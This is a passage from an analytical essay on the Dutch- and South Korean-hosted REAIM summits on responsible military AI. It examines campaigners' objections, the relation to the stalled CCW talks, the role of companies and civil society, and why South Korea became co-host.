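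The campaigners kept objecting after the first summit. Before the second, the Stop Killer Robots coalition wrote in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) that the texts launched in The Hague had fallen "woefully short" of calling for treaty talks, and that states should not let such initiatives distract them while the CCW stalled. It also warned about software that advises on targets, including a system that it said had suggested people for Israel to strike in Gaza. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons might not cover such a system, which supports the Dutch choice of a broad subject. But REAIM had set no binding rules for this software either, so the complaint about missing rules remained. Before the third summit, Stop Killer Robots (2026) repeated that neither of the first two had produced binding rules.

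### Did REAIM fill a gap left by the CCW?

Commentators often describe REAIM as one way around the blocked talks in Geneva. Events in Focus (2026), for example, explains how some states use the consensus rule as a veto, then lists the summit in The Hague among the conferences on autonomous weapons held elsewhere. In 2023 the International Committee of the Red Cross also counted the summit among the events that showed momentum on autonomous weapons.

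This account combines two separate problems with the CCW group. The group had no mandate to discuss military AI outside weapons, and it made slow progress on the weapons it did discuss. Evidence that the Dutch government wanted talks on the wider subject does not show that it was responding to the slow progress.

The ministers wrote to parliament before and after the summit that military AI was more than autonomous weapons. In his opening speech, *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit* (2023), Hoekstra asked participants to discuss everything from drone swarms to surveillance. According to Gizmodo's report on the summit, he told Reuters that this was a field without "guidelines, rules, frameworks, or agreements". He was exaggerating, since humanitarian law and the principles agreed in Geneva already existed, but the claim was closer to the truth for military uses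 of AI other than weapons. SIPRI's 2024 yearbook likewise described REAIM as a forum for risks beyond autonomous weapons.

Hoekstra did not mention the CCW or its stalled talks in any of his three speeches at the summit. *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table* (2023) even praised the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which is a protocol to the CCW, without naming the treaty. In the same speech he said that AI, being code that is neither good nor evil, required efforts "very different from traditional arms control". In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023), he said that AI was much more about risk management.

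This is a reasonable argument against banning military AI as a whole, but a much weaker one against banning one kind of weapon. States could prohibit fully autonomous weapons without prohibiting code, just as they prohibited blinding lasers without prohibiting other lasers.

The ministers came closest to linking the summit with the slow CCW talks when members of parliament pressed them. In the October debate, Van Dijk asked whether Hoekstra would seek agreements inside or outside the CCW, and Hoekstra pointed to the conference as a sign of the government's commitment. Hammelburg later asked whether it was worrying that there were still no concrete agreements on autonomous weapons. The ministers replied that the CCW talks were a priority, acknowledged the complicated international situation, and said the Netherlands was working for results, "among other things by organising REAIM". They presented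 the summit as a help to the CCW only after a question that invited them to, and they did not say that the slow talks were the reason for starting it.

Later officials have not said so either. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, Brekelmans (2026) said as defence minister that the Netherlands had started the summits because of the risks of military AI, such as mistaken targets, unclear accountability and escalation beyond human control.

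The silence is not conclusive, because the Netherlands was still negotiating in the CCW and had good reason not to call it a failure in public. Frustration with the Geneva talks also went back to at least 2019, so officials may well have had it in mind. But Knapen chose AI as the subject in October 2021, two months before the review conference that refused to open treaty negotiations. In the Dutch government's letter, he named the CCW, NATO and a series of German conferences as work that a Dutch initiative should build on. Seven months before the summit, the government also said that it did not intend to take decisions on autonomous weapons there, which it would have had little reason to do if it were looking for a way around the consensus rule.

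## Why companies and campaigners were invited, and why South Korea was co-host

Academics and campaign groups could already attend the talks in Geneva, but states ran them. In The Hague, the Dutch ministries let companies, universities and campaigners run much of the programme, and co-hosted the summit with South Korea. They explained to parliament at some length why they gave these groups that role, but hardly explained why they shared the hosting with South Korea.

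### The argument for inviting outsiders

Knapen gave the main reason in his October 2021 letter, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2021). New technology comes largely from the civilian sector, so he thought states should make agreements with other parties as well as with each other. For example, a firm may design a language model for offices and sell it to an army years later. Rules that bind only armed forces would then apply after the firm had decided how the model works and which data to train it on.

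Over the next fifteen months, ministers reduced the role they planned for companies. In the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (July 2022), Hoekstra and Ollongren no longer mentioned agreements with companies. Instead, they offered outsiders a platform to share experience and propose ways to carry out the joint agenda, and added that research and innovation needed room. By January 2023, they wanted a conversation. They did not explain the change, but agreements would have been hard to arrange, because nobody can make commitments for a whole industry and someone would have had to check compliance.

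The argument about civilian technology explains why the ministries wanted companies and universities, but not why they wanted campaigners, who do not build AI. Knapen also argued that agreements work better with wider support, but he was referring to support from countries. Hoekstra came closest to giving a reason in the committee debate of October 2022. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, he valued the contributions of the Red Cross and of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and said the government wanted to reach the same goal by a different route. He seems to have wanted outsiders partly for their knowledge, since he also wanted more discussion with experts, ethicists and others about the point at which a human must exercise judgement, because so much was still unknown.

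### How the ministries prepared

The ministries did not name the 17 governments with which they discussed the conference's political outcome. In June 2023, in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that the Call to Action came out of consultations with countries from all regions, which had been involved for a year and a half. These countries were probably the same 17, perhaps with others. The ministers wrote that the text also reflected conversations with companies, academics and civil society, but they gave no example of a change that any of these groups had prompted.

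According to Just Security, the regional consultations and exchanges with industry took place after Hoekstra's announcement at the UN in September 2022, and an expert workshop followed. But the ministers had already reported consultations in July, so the autumn rounds must have continued earlier work. The Dutch defence ministry organised the workshop, and experts who attended it wrote a book, *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, which the ministers expected to be published in early 2024.

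Delft University of Technology led a separate group of universities, whose call for papers led to a collection in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. The group mainly advised paying attention to how developers design a system and testing it in many settings, since the setting affects both how well it works and who is responsible for it. This supports Knapen's argument, because developers make many of these design and testing choices before an army uses the system.

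### An open programme and a closed meeting

The summit included talks between governments, which diplomats call "track 1", and talks in which officials and outsiders took part together, which they call "track 1.5".

From 1 December 2022, experts and other interested people could register for the open part. The Government of the Netherlands' *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023* lists some of the bodies that would host sessions, including the companies Airbus, Thales, IBM and BAE Systems, and the research institutes TNO, SIPRI and Chatham House. It also lists PAX and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

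*Diverse programme international summit on artificial intelligence* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), published in January, listed more than 35 break-out sessions. The ministers later counted more than 45, and outside organisations ran most of them. Several dozen companies were due to demonstrate products in an exhibition hall and explain how they developed AI responsibly. In the plenary sessions, the organisers showed a film about a fictional military operation that used AI to analyse data, and panels then discussed the problems it raised. Master's students played a simulation game about military AI, which also attracted many policymakers and soldiers.

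Three of the four companies on the December list are large defence suppliers, and only IBM comes close to the civilian developer Knapen had in mind. The organisers named these companies only as examples, but the format may still have appealed more to firms that already sell to armed forces than to firms whose civilian products armed forces later adopt. Companies were invited because of the second group, which has less reason to spend two days at a military conference.

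The open sessions brought out disagreement. According to Just Security, some industry representatives described their own efforts to solve ethical problems. The Future Combat Air System, Europe's largest defence project, for example, has an expert commission on responsible use and involves civil society. Other firms seemed to make and sell their systems with little transparency or concern for ethics. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted whether the idea of responsible AI could prevent unethical military uses.

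Governments met alone on the second day, so companies and campaigners could try to influence the Call to Action beforehand but could not take part in the ministers' meeting. The Government of the Netherlands' announcement of the text, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), makes this division slightly less clear. It credits government representatives with agreeing the Call, but then says that in it "the participating countries and other stakeholders" asked for more political attention.

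### China, Russia and the rest of the world

The Brussels Times' *International conference on the use of AI in the military* reports that the organisers invited China because, according to Dutch officials, it was a key player in AI. They left out Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

Leaving out Russia, a major military power, conflicted with Knapen's view that wider support makes agreements more effective. This mattered less than it would have in treaty negotiations, since the summit was only meant to set an agenda. A Russian minister's presence would also have been awkward, because Hoekstra accused Russia in his opening speech of violating humanitarian law in the most brutal way. The exclusion did not make the Call to Action easier to adopt, because states endorsed it individually and none could have blocked it.

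China's participation mattered more to the organisers. In June 2023 Hoekstra and Ollongren called China and the United States the two most important players in the field. With both among the endorsing states, the two ministers considered that they had achieved their goal of starting a broad worldwide dialogue.

Participants came from more than 100 countries, but Just Security argued that Western states and institutions were largely driving the subject, judging by the session organisers and prominent speakers. The December list supports this, because every company, campaign group, research institute and university on it is European or American. The format probably contributed, since running a session in The Hague takes staff, travel money and an existing interest in military AI, and European institutes were more likely to have all three.

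This is a serious weakness in a summit meant to set a worldwide agenda, since those who choose the topics and speakers have more influence than those who come to listen. It is harder to say whether this weakness reduced support for the summit. Brazil, for example, did not join the Call to Action, but it had its own reason for caution because it wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The Dutch government did more outside Europe afterwards. It paid the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation based in Geneva, to train officials in several regions who would then train others, and it promised to keep involving countries that had not endorsed the text. In Netherlands and You's *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024), the Dutch embassy in Seoul reported that follow-up meetings had taken place in Asia, Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Central Asia, with another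 for Europe and North America, and that Kenya and Singapore had become co-hosts of the second summit.

### When South Korea joined

In their January 2023 letter, also published by the Tweede Kamer, Hoekstra and Ollongren told parliament only that they had approached South Korea and found it willing to co-host. They did not say when or why they had asked.

They had not mentioned South Korea in their letter of July 2022. In its September announcement, the Dutch government named its defence ministry as the foreign ministry's partner, but named no other country as a partner. No one mentioned a co-host in the committee debate of 5 October, although Hoekstra talked about the conference at length.

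The earliest known record of the co-hosting arrangement is from 17 November 2022, when the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited President Yoon Suk Yeol in Seoul. In a joint statement, the Government of the Netherlands' *Gezamenlijke verklaring over de totstandkoming van een strategisch partnerschap* (2022), they declared a "strategic partnership" between their countries and agreed to co-host REAIM the following February. Two weeks later, the registration notice named South Korea.

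The Dutch ministries therefore probably made their approach in the autumn of 2022, though it could have been earlier. The two countries' defence ministers had met in June and their foreign ministers in Seoul in September. According to the joint statement, both pairs discussed security and defence cooperation, but Yoon and Rutte did not say whether the conference came up at either meeting. South Korea may also have been among the 17 governments with which the Dutch discussed the political outcome. In any case, the Netherlands announced the summit's name, venue and dates two months before South Korea's role became public.

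Kang (2023) wrote in the *Korea Times* article *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain* that the two governments held the summit as part of carrying out the November accord. This is misleading because, although the accord explains South Korea's part in the summit, Knapen had told the Dutch parliament about a conference on military AI thirteen months before Yoon and Rutte met.

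### What Seoul said it wanted

Before the summit, the Dutch government set out South Korea's aims in a short statement, *Co-hosting the REAIM 2023 Summit*. South Korea saw a growing need for international discussion of military AI and wanted to create political momentum for it. It had already put AI on the programme of the World Emerging Security Forum, its annual conference on new security threats. It also had a defence AI strategy and planned to use what it had learned from hosting a large conference on cyberspace in 2013.

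In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin* (2023), South Korea's then foreign minister called his country a leading Asian nation in AI development and said the summit's subject fitted the Yoon government's plan for a digital order based on freedom, solidarity and human rights. He thought action was especially important for South Korea because of North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles.

Park also expected resistance to controls. He said countries with AI might come into conflict with those without it, because AI matters so much to the economy that latecomers would object to any mechanism that kept them from developing their own. The Dutch ministers had not mentioned this objection to parliament. It helps explain why a government might prefer an open discussion to early limits on the technology.

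Yoon had a wider diplomatic aim. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon-Lutte Prime Minister, Korea-Netherlands Summit... "Upgrading to Strategic Partnership"*, he presented the co-hosting as part of the two countries' work for a rules-based international order. Yoon had taken office that May, and his government used the slogan "Global Pivotal State" for the larger role it wanted South Korea to play in world affairs. In their joint statement, he and Rutte described their countries as "middle-powers" with open, high-tech economies. During the summit, Joanne Doornewaard, the Dutch ambassador in Seoul, called it a good example of how smaller and medium-sized countries can start international discussions, according to Kang.

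### Why the Netherlands may have asked South Korea

The Dutch ministries did not say at the time why they approached South Korea rather than, for instance, Japan or Singapore, so any explanation is an inference.

The Dutch may have wanted a partner in another region. In June 2023 Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that a second summit in South Korea would encourage regional involvement, though they were describing the benefits of an offer they had already received. Choosing South Korea broadened the range of regions more than the range of opinion, because it is an ally of the United States and had signed a joint paper with the Americans and four of their other allies in the Geneva talks. Brazil or South Africa would have done more to answer the charge of Western dominance, but they were less likely to agree with the Dutch plan.

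Technology and trade ties are a more convincing explanation, mainly because of the timing. A month before Rutte's visit, Dutch and Korean officials had agreed to work more closely on semiconductors, hydrogen and economic security, and most of the joint statement was about these subjects. The day after REAIM ended, Park was still in The Hague for a discussion of supply chains and economic security, which the Clingendael Institute announced in *South Korea and the Netherlands* (2023). Yoon later listed the second summit under "technology security", according to the South Korean presidential office. The two governments were looking for joint projects, and a conference three months away was an easy one to add. The visit may have influenced the choice of co-host more than any comparison of possible partners did.

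*ROK NL Forum 2025 Position Paper 003* (2025), published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, described the two countries as "uniquely positioned to move from convergence to co-leadership". This was advice about the future of the partnership and does little to explain the choice made in 2022.

The North Korean threat explains South Korea's interest in military AI better than it explains why the Dutch chose South Korea as co-host. It also gives South Korea a reason to want such weapons. A 2021 paper on autonomous weapons, published by the Tweede Kamer, opens with the SGR-A1, a Samsung sentry gun in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas that can operate autonomously. Like the Netherlands with its Goalkeeper, South Korea had automated defences it meant to keep, and both countries wanted international norms. This may have made it easier to agree on a summit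 about responsible use, but it also made both hosts unlikely to push for strict limits.

### What co-hosting involved, and what followed

South Korea played a modest part in the first summit. The two Dutch ministries organised the event, and Park co-hosted it. His government had promised to encourage companies, academics and others to attend and contribute to the discussions. At the end, Park urged other countries to support the Call to Action. Neither government's account of the summit mentions South Korea helping to draft that text or choose the sessions.

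Park's most important contribution was announcing that South Korea would host a second summit. He cited the precedent of the Nuclear Security Summit, which had moved from Washington to Seoul and then to The Hague. Without his offer, REAIM might have remained a single Dutch conference, although Hoekstra and Ollongren had written in 2022 that they did not want a one-off event.

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, and the Netherlands was again a co-host (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, 2024). Later that year the two countries proposed a resolution on military AI in the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in December. Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. A week later, Dutch and Korean ministers met in Seoul and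 reaffirmed their support for REAIM and the UN resolutions (Government of the Netherlands, *Joint statement between the Minister of Foreign Affairs and the Trade Minister*, 2026).
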